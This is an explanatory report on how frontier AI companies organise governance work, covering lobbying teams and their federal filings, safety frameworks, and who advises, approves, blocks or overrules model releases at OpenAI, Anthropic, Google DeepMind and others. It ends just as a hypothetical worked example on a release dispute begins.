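# Governance teams inside frontier AI companies: their roles, priorities and transparency

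## What counts as a governance team in an AI company

Frontier AI companies train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Others include Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Besides researchers and engineers, these companies employ people who deal with governments, write and apply internal safety rules, study the effects of AI on society and advise boards of directors. People in the field call this work AI governance, and often call the companies "labs".

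The work of governance teams inside AI companies is hard to describe from outside. In 2023 Igor Ivanov compiled a list of organisations working on AI governance, most of them non-profits. For the larger non-profits, Ivanov described their areas of work and usually how they influenced policy. Ivanov warned that a shorter part on teams inside companies was probably far less complete, because companies are less open about this work. Ivanov could name a few of Anthropic's policy goals, such as outside audits of models and advance registration of large training runs. Ivanov found some sources on Google DeepMind but could not form a full picture, and left out a description to avoid misleading readers.

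Secrecy was only one reason governance teams were hard to identify. Another was that different jobs could be grouped together. Ivanov's entry for OpenAI listed both advocacy for an international regulator and research on the social effects of AI under a single public policy team, but a company may give those jobs to different people.

A governance team is the staff whose main job is to shape rules about AI, either the state's or the company's own. This excludes people whose main job is something else, such as a chief executive who testifies before a parliament or an engineer who fills in a safety checklist.

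### Four functions

Governance work divides into public policy, risk governance, policy research and board-level oversight. These are kinds of task rather than departments, so a team may do more than one of them or share one with other teams.

Public policy staff, called global affairs or government affairs at some companies, deal with legislators, regulators and officials. They include any registered lobbyists. They typically work out the company's position on a proposed law and argue for it. The job also has a technical side. Google DeepMind's *Senior Standards and Governance Manager, DeepMind* (2026), a post advertised in July 2026, involves work with international standards bodies, on procedures for governments' own tests of models (including classified tests), and on positions about how regulators should oversee advanced systems.

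Risk governance is the set of internal roles and procedures for deciding whether a model is safe enough to train, use internally or release. The role described in Google DeepMind's job advertisement *Research Scientist, FSF Risk Modeling and Governance, DeepMind* involves judging whether the safeguards on a new model have reduced its dangers enough for launch. The successful applicant also updates the company's safety rules, takes part in model launch processes and writes its published safety reports. Only some people in risk governance hold a decision right, the formal power to approve, delay or block an action. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling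 Officer, approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models.

Policy research produces knowledge about AI and its governance for the company's leaders or the public. A typical example is a briefing for executives on how governments might respond to a new capability. Google DeepMind's spring 2026 job advertisement, *Researcher, Frontier Strategy & Governance*, lists such briefings as the first duty. The team's members come from fields such as political science, economics and security. Anthropic does much of its policy research in the Anthropic Institute, which is separate from its Public Policy organisation and studies how people use AI and how it affects jobs.

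Directors carry out board-level oversight. They are not staff, so they fit the definition of a governance team only loosely, but governance staff write the papers they read, and company rules give them a role in the process. They typically review major models before release. OpenAI (2025) gave its board's Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Anthropic's board approves changes to the safety policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects a majority of the board. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request outside review of the company's risk assessments. Google's AGI Futures Council has weaker formal powers. It offers recommendations on the long-term risks and opportunities of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes it as a mix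 of senior managers and directors of the parent company, Alphabet. A separate forum inside Google DeepMind approves model releases.

Much of this evidence comes from job advertisements, which show what a company wanted somebody to do. Only an insider could confirm that the person hired does that work, or that executives read the briefings.

### Neighbouring work

Four other kinds of work are closely related to governance, and some people who do them have "safety" or "alignment" in their job titles.

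Alignment research is the technical study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Governance changes rules rather than models. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework listed Superalignment, then the company's main alignment group, and Policy Research as separate teams. But team names are a poor guide to this distinction. Until early 2026, OpenAI also had a seven-person "mission alignment" team, whose name is not evidence that it did alignment research. The team existed to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

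Risk governance staff write rules for the company itself, while trust and safety staff write rules for the people who use its products. Trust and safety staff decide, for example, which images users may generate, and they act against people who break the rules. They would count as a governance team only on a loose reading of the definition. Google has separate executives for trust and safety and for responsible development. Richardson and King (2026) signed *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* as vice president for Trust & Safety at Google and vice president for Responsibility at Google DeepMind, respectively.

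Legal compliance is harder to separate, because the law has started to require what companies once did by choice. One test is whether the task would exist without the statute. Anthropic divides its documents in a similar way. Its Responsible Scaling Policy contains the rules it chose for itself, and separate compliance documents cover laws such as California's SB 53. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which may go further than the law. The two OpenAI documents can define catastrophic risk differently. In the legal document, the risks in scope include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

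Risk governance and compliance overlap more in their people than in their documents. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Compliance Officer and the General Counsel can all propose changes to the company's legal framework, and the legal function runs the process. The boundary between risk governance and compliance also moves over time. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that companies' voluntary frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The same person can therefore start a task as risk governance and be doing it as compliance a few years later.

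Finally, government sales means persuading public agencies to buy and use AI. Sales staff may meet the same officials as the public policy team, but their goal is to win a contract.

### Two hard cases

Every definition has awkward cases, and two of them affect how an outsider would count governance staff.

One such team measures dangerous capabilities. It tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network. This experimental work looks like technical research, but its results determine which of the company's rules apply. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after testing a forthcoming model called Astra, the company could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches a Critical threshold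 needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI has also said that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not show that they were below it.

Companies put governance teams in different parts of the organisation. In 2024 Google DeepMind advertised for a Frontier Safety and Governance team that evaluated dangerous capabilities, helped build the safety framework and studied how institutions might govern AI. The team's director, Allan Dafoe, listed the same mix of work in a biography from July of that year. By 2026 the company was advertising separately for a Frontier Strategy and Governance team and for risk modelling under the safety framework. This suggests that it has split the work, though advertisements alone can't establish that. Anthropic has put its Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what its models can do, in the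 Anthropic Institute alongside its economists.

Whether a team counts as a governance team should depend on what happens to its results. A team is doing risk governance if it reports its measurements, with recommendations, to the people who decide about a model, and technical research if it designs tests only to advance the science. On paper, OpenAI's Preparedness team met the standard for risk governance in 2023, since it ran evaluations and sent regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. The Frontier Red Team is harder to classify. Anthropic describes the Institute's purpose as telling the world what the company is learning, which suggests policy research. But the company's internal decisions also require evidence, and Anthropic assigns the job of supplying it to "internal subject matter experts" without naming their team.

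A dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team shows why counting functions is safer than counting team names. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this in a statement added to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an article based on that report. Its spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in separate subject areas are now responsible for the work. Whether that is still a "team" is partly a question of wording. The function survives on either account, though it may be weaker if nobody below the head of safety sees all the risks together, which outsiders cannot check.

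Executives who sell to governments are the other case that is hard to classify. FedScoop's *Anthropic taps Microsoft, AWS alum Teresa Carlson to lead public sector work* reports that Anthropic appointed Carlson as its first global head of public sector. She had run federal sales at Microsoft and built up the public sector business of Amazon Web Services. Because of that background, and because Anthropic has a separate head of public policy, the post counts as government sales and falls outside the definition.

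There is a case for counting some government sales work as governance. Carlson joined while Anthropic was suing the US administration, after a disagreement with the Department of Defense over the use of its AI had led to a government-wide ban. When a supplier and a ministry argue about permitted uses, they are arguing about rules for AI, which a contract may settle before any legislature does. Anthropic's own policy reflects this by requiring the Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts for consistency with it. That review is governance work, but negotiating the sale counts only if the executive also spends a large share of their time trying to change law or policy. Registration as a lobbyist would be good public evidence of that.

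### The documents, and the non-profits outside

Four types of document come up again and again in this subject, and companies do not always use the same names for them.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one requires. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection, explains how the company tests for them, and describes the measures that follow. Such policies change often, so anyone who quotes one should give the version. Google DeepMind published its first version in May 2024 and version 3.1 in April 2026, while Anthropic went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 between February and July 2026.

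AI companies release a system card, or model card, with a particular model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies split this material between documents. Google DeepMind, for example, puts full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards.

A risk report is a periodic assessment of the severe risks that a company's models pose. Anthropic has committed to publish one every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The public version may leave out sensitive passages, but Anthropic has promised to note each omission.

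Companies write all three of these documents about themselves. They also write their own lobbying filings, but the law requires these and sets their contents. In the United States, companies with in-house lobbyists report to Congress every quarter on what they spent, which issues and bills they worked on, and who did the lobbying. The filings do not include what anyone said in a meeting.

Outside the companies, non-profit policy organisations such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) study and propose rules for AI without selling AI models or distributing profits to owners. GovAI began at the University of Oxford and later became independent, according to the Oxford Martin School's profile *Allan Dafoe*. It lists its staff publicly by name and role, including its hiring specialists. Dafoe, who founded GovAI, now leads frontier strategy and governance at Google DeepMind and remains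 a GovAI affiliate.

### Which companies have which functions

There is public evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind perform all four functions. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI have published safety frameworks and lobby in Washington. Microsoft also supports research on the economic effects of AI, and a board committee reviews its responsible AI work. DeepSeek has disclosed very little about who does this work. An entry in the table's right-hand column means that outsiders know little or nothing about the function, though the company may still have people doing it.

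| Company | Functions on the public record | Functions with little or nothing public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public policy, risk governance, policy research, board-level oversight | None |
| Anthropic | Public policy, risk governance, policy research, board-level oversight | None |
| Google DeepMind | Public policy, risk governance, policy research, board-level oversight | None |
| Microsoft | Public policy, risk governance, policy research, board-level oversight | None |
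| Meta | Public policy, risk governance | Policy research, board-level oversight |
| Amazon | Public policy, risk governance | Policy research, board-level oversight |
| xAI | Public policy, risk governance | Policy research, board-level oversight |
| DeepSeek | None | Public policy, risk governance, policy research, board-level oversight |

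## Public policy teams and lobbying

Public policy is the easiest of the four functions to study from outside because companies file quarterly reports on their lobbying of the US government. The reports are much less useful for finding out who runs a policy team or how many people work in it, so outsiders depend on company announcements, job advertisements and journalists for that information.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

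Chris Lehane runs OpenAI's global affairs team. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that the team had grown from three people to 35. It is probably larger now, because the company has kept hiring. Ann O'Leary became OpenAI's vice president of global policy in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026). O'Leary came from a law firm and had earlier been chief of staff to California's governor. OpenAI also hired lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google that spring, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026).

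OpenAI hired three people in September 2026 to work on policy in the US states. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* lists them as Jessica Schumer for the Northeast, Caulder Harvill-Childs for the Southeast and Thomas MacLellan for state policy on cyber defence. Schumer had run Amazon's public policy work in New York, and Harvill-Childs had managed public policy for Meta. The hires fit an approach that Lehane calls "reverse federalism", in which a few large states adopt similar rules that become a national standard in practice without Congress passing a law.

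Sarah Heck leads Anthropic's Public Policy organisation. Heck was previously the company's head of external affairs, and before that worked at the payments company Stripe and on the White House National Security Council. Anthropic announced the appointment in 2026, along with plans to open its first Washington office that spring. The team had reportedly tripled in 2025, but the announcement gave no headcount, so it is unclear how many people were added.

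Lobbying filings provide a narrower count, but one with a known starting number. Anthropic's *Lobbying Registration* (2024) lists one in-house lobbyist. The number had grown to four by the third quarter of 2025, according to the legislative tracking site Legis1, and to seven by early 2026. Anthropic had been paying an outside firm, Aquia Group, since March 2023, a year before it registered its own lobbyist.

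In August 2026 Anthropic created the post of chief global affairs officer and gave it to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace until July. A company spokesperson told Reuters that Cuéllar reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. This is the only appointment described here for which a company has stated the reporting line. Heck's team may now report to Cuéllar, but coverage of the appointment did not confirm this.

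Cuéllar left the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he had joined in January, to take the job. The four-seat trust elects most of the board that now supervises him. There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job affected his conduct as a trustee. But outsiders can't tell when he and the company began discussing the job, and it is harder to regard trustees as independent if the company may later employ them.

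Most of these people have worked in government, as lobbying filings help show, because new lobbyists must list their former official posts. Of the three lobbyists Anthropic added in early 2026, one had been President Biden's liaison to the Senate and another had left a Democratic congressman's office that January. Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, an outside firm, lists four lobbyists in its *Lobbying Registration* (2025), which covers its work for Anthropic from December 2025. The two with former official posts had both worked for Republicans. Anthropic's own filing alone therefore gives a lopsided picture of whom the company can reach.

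### Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

The larger companies had big policy operations long before anyone proposed laws on frontier AI, so it is hard to identify the part that deals with frontier AI. In 2025 the executives in charge were Kent Walker at Google, Brad Smith at Microsoft, Joel Kaplan at Meta and David Zapolsky at Amazon. All four had responsibilities far beyond AI. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) notes that the biggest technology companies also lobby on matters such as content moderation, digital taxes, trade and privacy.

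Meta had 86 federal lobbyists and Alphabet had 88 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). These counts are probably not comparable with Anthropic's seven, since they seem to include people at outside firms. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reported a total of 324 lobbyists for six companies in the second quarter. It is unknown how many of them spend much time on AI. A simple count of AI lobbyists includes those who mention AI once in a year as well as those who work on nothing else. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted this way and found more than 3,500 AI lobbyists in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists.

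Google DeepMind has its own policy staff, but Alphabet files lobbying reports through subsidiaries such as Google and YouTube, so Google DeepMind's share is reported only as part of a larger total.

There is even less evidence on xAI. The campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) lists $190,000 of federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 by X, the social network that merged with xAI in 2025, but that sum covers the social media business as well as the AI developer. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which has its own long-standing interests in Washington, so some lobbying on AI may appear under SpaceX's name.

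### The daily work

Policy staff usually start by reading bills, working out which would affect the company and following those through committees. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) cites an American Action Forum count of at least 99 AI-related bills introduced in the current Congress by October 2026. The list a company follows can grow quickly. Anthropic's lobbying reports include three numbered bills for the first quarter of 2026 and twelve for the second.

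Once the company has a position on a proposed regulation, staff write a comment to the agency, which normally publishes it. For a bill, they suggest wording for an amendment, and that wording usually stays private. Anthropic often describes its interest in a bill as "provisions related to" a subject, which suggests that it was concerned with particular clauses.

Once a company has a position, it has to explain that position to officials. In the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI contacted Congress, the White House, the Departments of Commerce and State, and the Small Business Administration. It lobbied on subjects including cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Much of this work is teaching, since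 few congressional offices have staff who know how a frontier model works. Lobbying also gives the company a chance to choose which facts a busy official hears first.

Companies also look for allies, because a legislator may discount what a single interested company wants. Some of this work appears in state filings, since federal lobbying reports don't cover state campaigns of this kind. OpenAI (2026) filed a statement with California's Secretary of State in January, signed by O'Leary, about the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, whose registered name identifies OpenAI as a sponsor.

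When an executive testifies before a committee, the policy team typically drafts the opening statement and rehearses likely questions. Outsiders can read the testimony, but not the drafts or the advice behind it.

Job advertisements are the best public evidence of how companies divide these tasks. Anthropic's *Political Programs Lead* (2026), posted on 2 October, is unusually detailed. The person hired will brief candidates in both parties on AI policy, prepare Anthropic's executives to talk to presidential campaigns, organise local supporters in priority states, and manage the company's political giving. They will report to the head of "Political Programs, Campaigns & Coalitions" and work with separate Federal, State and Local, Policy, and Communications teams. The salary is $295,000 to $345,000.

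The advertisement is good evidence that those teams existed in October 2026, at least on paper, and that Anthropic was prepared to pay for this work. It also suggests that the programme was new, because the person hired will design it. Bruce Freed, president of the non-partisan Center for Political Accountability, said in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026) that he had not seen a company set up such formal engagement with presidential campaigns. He read it as an attempt to shape or fend off regulation. In the advertisement, Anthropic describes the aim as helping candidates to understand AI and the case for governing it well. Both accounts may be true, and the advertisement alone is not enough to settle the question.

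A job advertisement doesn't prove that the company filled the post. Companies also write advertisements to attract applicants, so they have a reason to emphasize a job's influence and leave out its routine parts. Several advertisements over a few years are more informative than one, because changes in duties and team names show where a company is expanding. Even then, they show hiring plans rather than the number of staff.

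### How a federal lobbying filing works

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires a company with its own lobbyists to register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbying firm must register separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an annual audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, lists these thresholds.

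Frontier AI companies easily exceed those sums, so the definition of a lobbyist matters more. An employee counts as a lobbyist if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their working time on lobbying over three months. A lobbying contact is, roughly, a communication with a member of Congress, congressional staff or a senior executive official about legislation, regulation, or a federal programme or contract. Preparation and research done to support such contacts count towards the 20%.

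Lobbying contacts don't include testimony to a congressional committee, comments sent in response to an agency's published request, speeches or articles. A policy team can therefore do a great deal to influence a law through staff who never appear in a filing. A chief executive who meets senators several times a year will normally fall below the 20% threshold too.

Registered companies report every quarter on their lobbying spending, the general issue areas, the specific issues and bills, the parts of government they contacted and the lobbyists who worked on each area. They don't have to say whether they supported a bill, how much they spent on it, whom they met or what they asked for.

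GAO checks a sample of lobbying disclosure reports each year. In the latest round, its auditors interviewed the filers of 101 reports and asked for supporting documents. They estimated that filers could document their income or expenses for 94% of reports, and all of the individual lobbyists for 80%. About 22% of reports may not have properly disclosed lobbyists' former government posts.

Those results are better evidence of honest record-keeping than of complete disclosure. The law does not require GAO to look for organisations that failed to register, or to check whether a report covers all the lobbying that took place. Filers don't have to keep supporting documents, though official guidance recommends it. Enforcement is modest. By December 2025, the US Attorney's Office in Washington had received 12,391 referrals for missing reports from the filing years 2016 to 2025, and the lobbyists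 had since filed in only about 46% of those cases. The office had one full-time employee assigned to the work, helped by three part-time paralegals and by prosecutors as needed.

### One filing, field by field

The report that Anthropic (2026) filed on 20 April 2026, for January to March, is a typical example.

The report's first fields identify the registrant, which does the lobbying, and the client it represents. Anthropic is both, because this is an in-house report. Outside firms such as Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid file their own reports, so a search for Anthropic as the registrant won't return them.

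The reported spending is $1,560,000, a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000, with no breakdown. Companies sometimes correct these estimates. Anthropic first reported $910,000 for the second quarter of 2025 and later amended it to $920,000, according to Legilist, a site that copies the federal data.

Anthropic used accounting Method A, which follows the definitions in the lobbying law. The alternatives follow the tax code, where "lobbying" can include some state-level work and appeals to the public, so two companies that use different methods aren't measuring quite the same thing.

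Anthropic gave three general issue codes, for the computer industry, science and technology, and defence. The lists of specific issues under each code are almost the same. They include the KIDS Act (a bill on children's online safety) and the AI OVERWATCH Act, in connection with export controls and "distillation" (training one model on the outputs of another). They also mention defence procurement and "acceptable use policy", wording that matches the subject of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The lists show that the dispute had become a lobbying matter, but not what Anthropic asked anyone to do about it.

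Some entries may be out of date. The list includes the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation on chip exports that the Commerce Department had said in May 2025 it would rescind. A company has little reason to delete an old entry, since keeping it does no harm and omitting an issue could break the law.

The company listed contacts with the House, the Senate and the White House Office, but not with the Defense Department, even though it was in an open conflict with the department. The omission is not necessarily an error, because the field covers only contacts by the company's lobbyists. Executives, lawyers and sales staff who negotiate with a department may not qualify as lobbyists.

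Seven people appear as lobbyists under every code. Three are marked as new, with their former government posts listed. That field is blank for the other four, but they may still have worked in government, because lobbyists have to list those posts only when a company first adds them. Mary Croghan, one of the four, had spent three and a half years in the House, according to Legis1. Sarah Heck is not among the seven. The head of a public policy team can spend most of the week on strategy and management and stay under the lobbying threshold, so the list of lobbyists gives only a minimum size for the team and is a poor guide to who leads it.

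The last fields are for foreign entities with an interest in the lobbying and for lobbyists' criminal convictions. Anthropic reported neither.

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists seven issue codes, up from three in an earlier filing, and names fewer lobbyists under the new ones. Only Leah Graham and Anthony Cimino lobbied on consumer safety, which meant two bills on children and AI. Jared Powell, Justin Maturo and Cimino handled energy. These lists are the closest thing in a public document to an organisation chart of the lobbying team. The Commerce and Treasury Departments also appear for the first time. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic in June that took its models offline, and that the company scrambled to negotiate. One bill in the lobbying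 report has no number and may have been a draft not yet introduced. If so, lobbyists were discussing its text before most of the public could read it.

### Totals, and the European register

The reports are free to read in a federal database and give exact figures. Anthropic's $1.56 million for the first quarter of 2026 comes directly from its filing, as does OpenAI's $890,000 for the last quarter of 2025 (*LD-2 Disclosure Form*, 2026). Journalists and campaign groups took the later totals in the table from the filings. Meta's total comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

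| Company | Quarter | Federal lobbying | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | July–September 2026 | $5.9 million | Gold |
| Amazon | July–September 2025 | $4.4 million | Axios |
| Google | April–June 2026 | $3.57 million | Axios |
| Microsoft | April–June 2026 | $2.69 million | Axios |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $2.11 million | Infobae |
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | $1.53 million | Infobae |
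| X (merged with xAI) | January–March 2026 | $0.19 million | Tech Oversight |

The figures come from different quarters, and Amazon's is a year older than Meta's, so the table is more useful for orders of magnitude than for close comparisons. The general ranking is probably sound. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021 and Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

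Lobbying spending is growing fastest at the two specialist AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and almost six times as much in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending rose from $560,000 to $1.53 million over the same period. Meta spent less in early 2026 than a year before, though it still spends nearly three times as much as Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably spend nearly all of this money on AI issues. The AI share could be large or small for Meta or Amazon, and the disclosure form has no field for it, so the usual headline that technology giants outspend AI companies is less informative than it looks.

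POGO, a watchdog group, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million or so on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, but the companies' own totals add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using a different accounting method, which would make Nvidia's figure hard to compare with the others but wouldn't change the sum of the three. A likelier explanation is that POGO also counted income reported by outside lobbying firms. If so, it may have counted some money twice, since a company's own total should already include what it pays those firms.

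The European Union's transparency register covers lobbying of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Organisations have to join it before they can do certain things, such as meet a commissioner. They declare their lobbying costs once a year, as a range instead of a figure. They also state how many full-time equivalents do the work, which US filings do not. The register names only the person responsible for EU relations and those with passes to the Parliament, so most of the people counted remain anonymous, while a US filing names every registered lobbyist.

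The Commission separately publishes the dates and subjects of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. There is no such list for companies in the United States, which report that they contacted the Senate but not how many times, or whether by phone or in person.

Reported lobbying spending in Brussels and Washington is not directly comparable. The EU register covers indirect work such as position papers and public campaigns, whereas in Washington a position paper counts only if its writers meant it to support a lobbying contact.

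## Who decides whether a model is released

Unlike lobbyists, the people who approve AI models for release don't have to put their names on a public filing, so outsiders have to rely on the procedures that companies publish in their safety frameworks. These documents set out who should decide, but only an insider could confirm that a particular decision followed them.

People involved in a release decision may have the power to advise, by making a recommendation that someone else can reject; to approve, by giving consent that the launch requires; to block, by stopping a launch that others want; or to overrule, by reversing a decision someone else has made. Job titles do little to show who holds which power, and a body called a safety committee could hold any of them or none.

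### OpenAI's path to launch

The latest full text of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to be version 2, from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

The process starts with automated tests of every model that the framework covers. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. For each test, staff choose in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a capability threshold. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't, or ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. A high score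 isn't decisive, because the group also considers how reliable the tests are.

If a model crosses a threshold, staff must also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited launch. OpenAI expects the group to keep its proposals as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

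The group only gives advice. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the last word within the group. Leaders can also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". This rule is sensible because a committee that never reached a conclusion could otherwise hold up a product forever, but it leaves the company's main internal safety body without power to approve or block a launch.

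The board holds the power to stop a launch. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from the company's leaders, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a more continuous process, in which a model has to pass a safety review before it advances from one stage to the next. The first important decision therefore comes well before public release. The board committee oversees these decisions. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review them, so a model could advance without the group's involvement.

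### Anthropic's path to launch

Anthropic bases its procedure on periodic risk reports instead of individual model launches. Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, internal experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then look for gaps and weak methods, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or deploy models can go ahead.

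The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the decision, along with the report and the internal comments, only after the two executives have approved it.

One exception applies when Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk to the world, but argues that its own model adds little because competitors already sell similar ones. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis. If that argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. This is a real constraint because it covers the cases where a company is most likely to excuse itself. Its weakness is that somebody has to judge whether the argument played a "major role", and the policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for questions of interpretation.

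If a model is ready for launch between two risk reports and is significantly more capable than the models whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish an analysis of it. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions whether or not this analysis is required. Models that stay inside the company also get some scrutiny, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review before internal deployment.

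On a plain reading, the Responsible Scaling Officer can block a launch by withholding approval, which nobody on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can do. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and it doesn't specify who appoints the officer or who can remove them, so it is unclear how strong this veto is. The officer would have much less power if the chief executive could replace them at will than if only the board could dismiss them.

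Some protections at Anthropic make it harder to hide a dispute. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one board member must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether it made good decisions.

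In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator thezvi counted the veto points for executives, the board and the Trust among the few parts of the rewritten policy that matter. But thezvi also argued that the whole arrangement depends on trusting Anthropic, because the company can change the text at any time. This slightly overstates Anthropic's freedom to make changes, since the board has to approve them. But the Trust only has a right to be consulted, so it could lose its veto over marginal-risk cases without its agreement.

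### Google DeepMind and the other companies

Google DeepMind has several review bodies whose powers are unclear. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework named three councils that might review and approve the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous capability level: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Google joined the names with "and/or", so readers could not tell which councils had to approve. Releases now go to a forum inside Google DeepMind rather than the advisory AGI Futures Council, but public evidence doesn't show who sits on that forum or whether it could refuse a launch the chief executive wanted.

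*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve published policies and is the best overview for the remaining companies. As of December 2025, the policies of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI all contained conditions for halting deployment, but only those of Microsoft and Meta also contained conditions for halting development.

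A company can set a condition for halting development without saying who has the power to halt it. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, but that promise does not specify who decides whether those conditions are met. Amazon made the team developing the model responsible for applying safeguards, and that team also has the most to lose from a delay. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which commits it to very little. Microsoft is the most specific of the four. It sorts models into low, medium, high and critical risk, and the 2025 version of its framework leaves the final decision to the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates.

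In the table, "not public" means that public evidence does not clearly show who holds the power. The last four rows reflect the companies' 2025 policies, which they may have revised since.

| Company | Advises | Approves | Can block | Can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Safety and Security Committee | Board |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, usually with outside comments | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Either of them, by withholding approval; also the board or the Trust in marginal-risk cases | No specific power in the policy |
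| Google DeepMind | AGI Futures Council | A forum inside Google DeepMind | Not public | Not public |
| Microsoft | Not public | Executives responsible for AI governance, or delegates | Not public | Not public |
| Meta | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Amazon | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| xAI | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

### A worked example

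Suppose a new model crosses the threshold for helping people with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The company's advisers conclude that users could get around the safeguards too easily. The chief executive disagrees and wants to launch next week.

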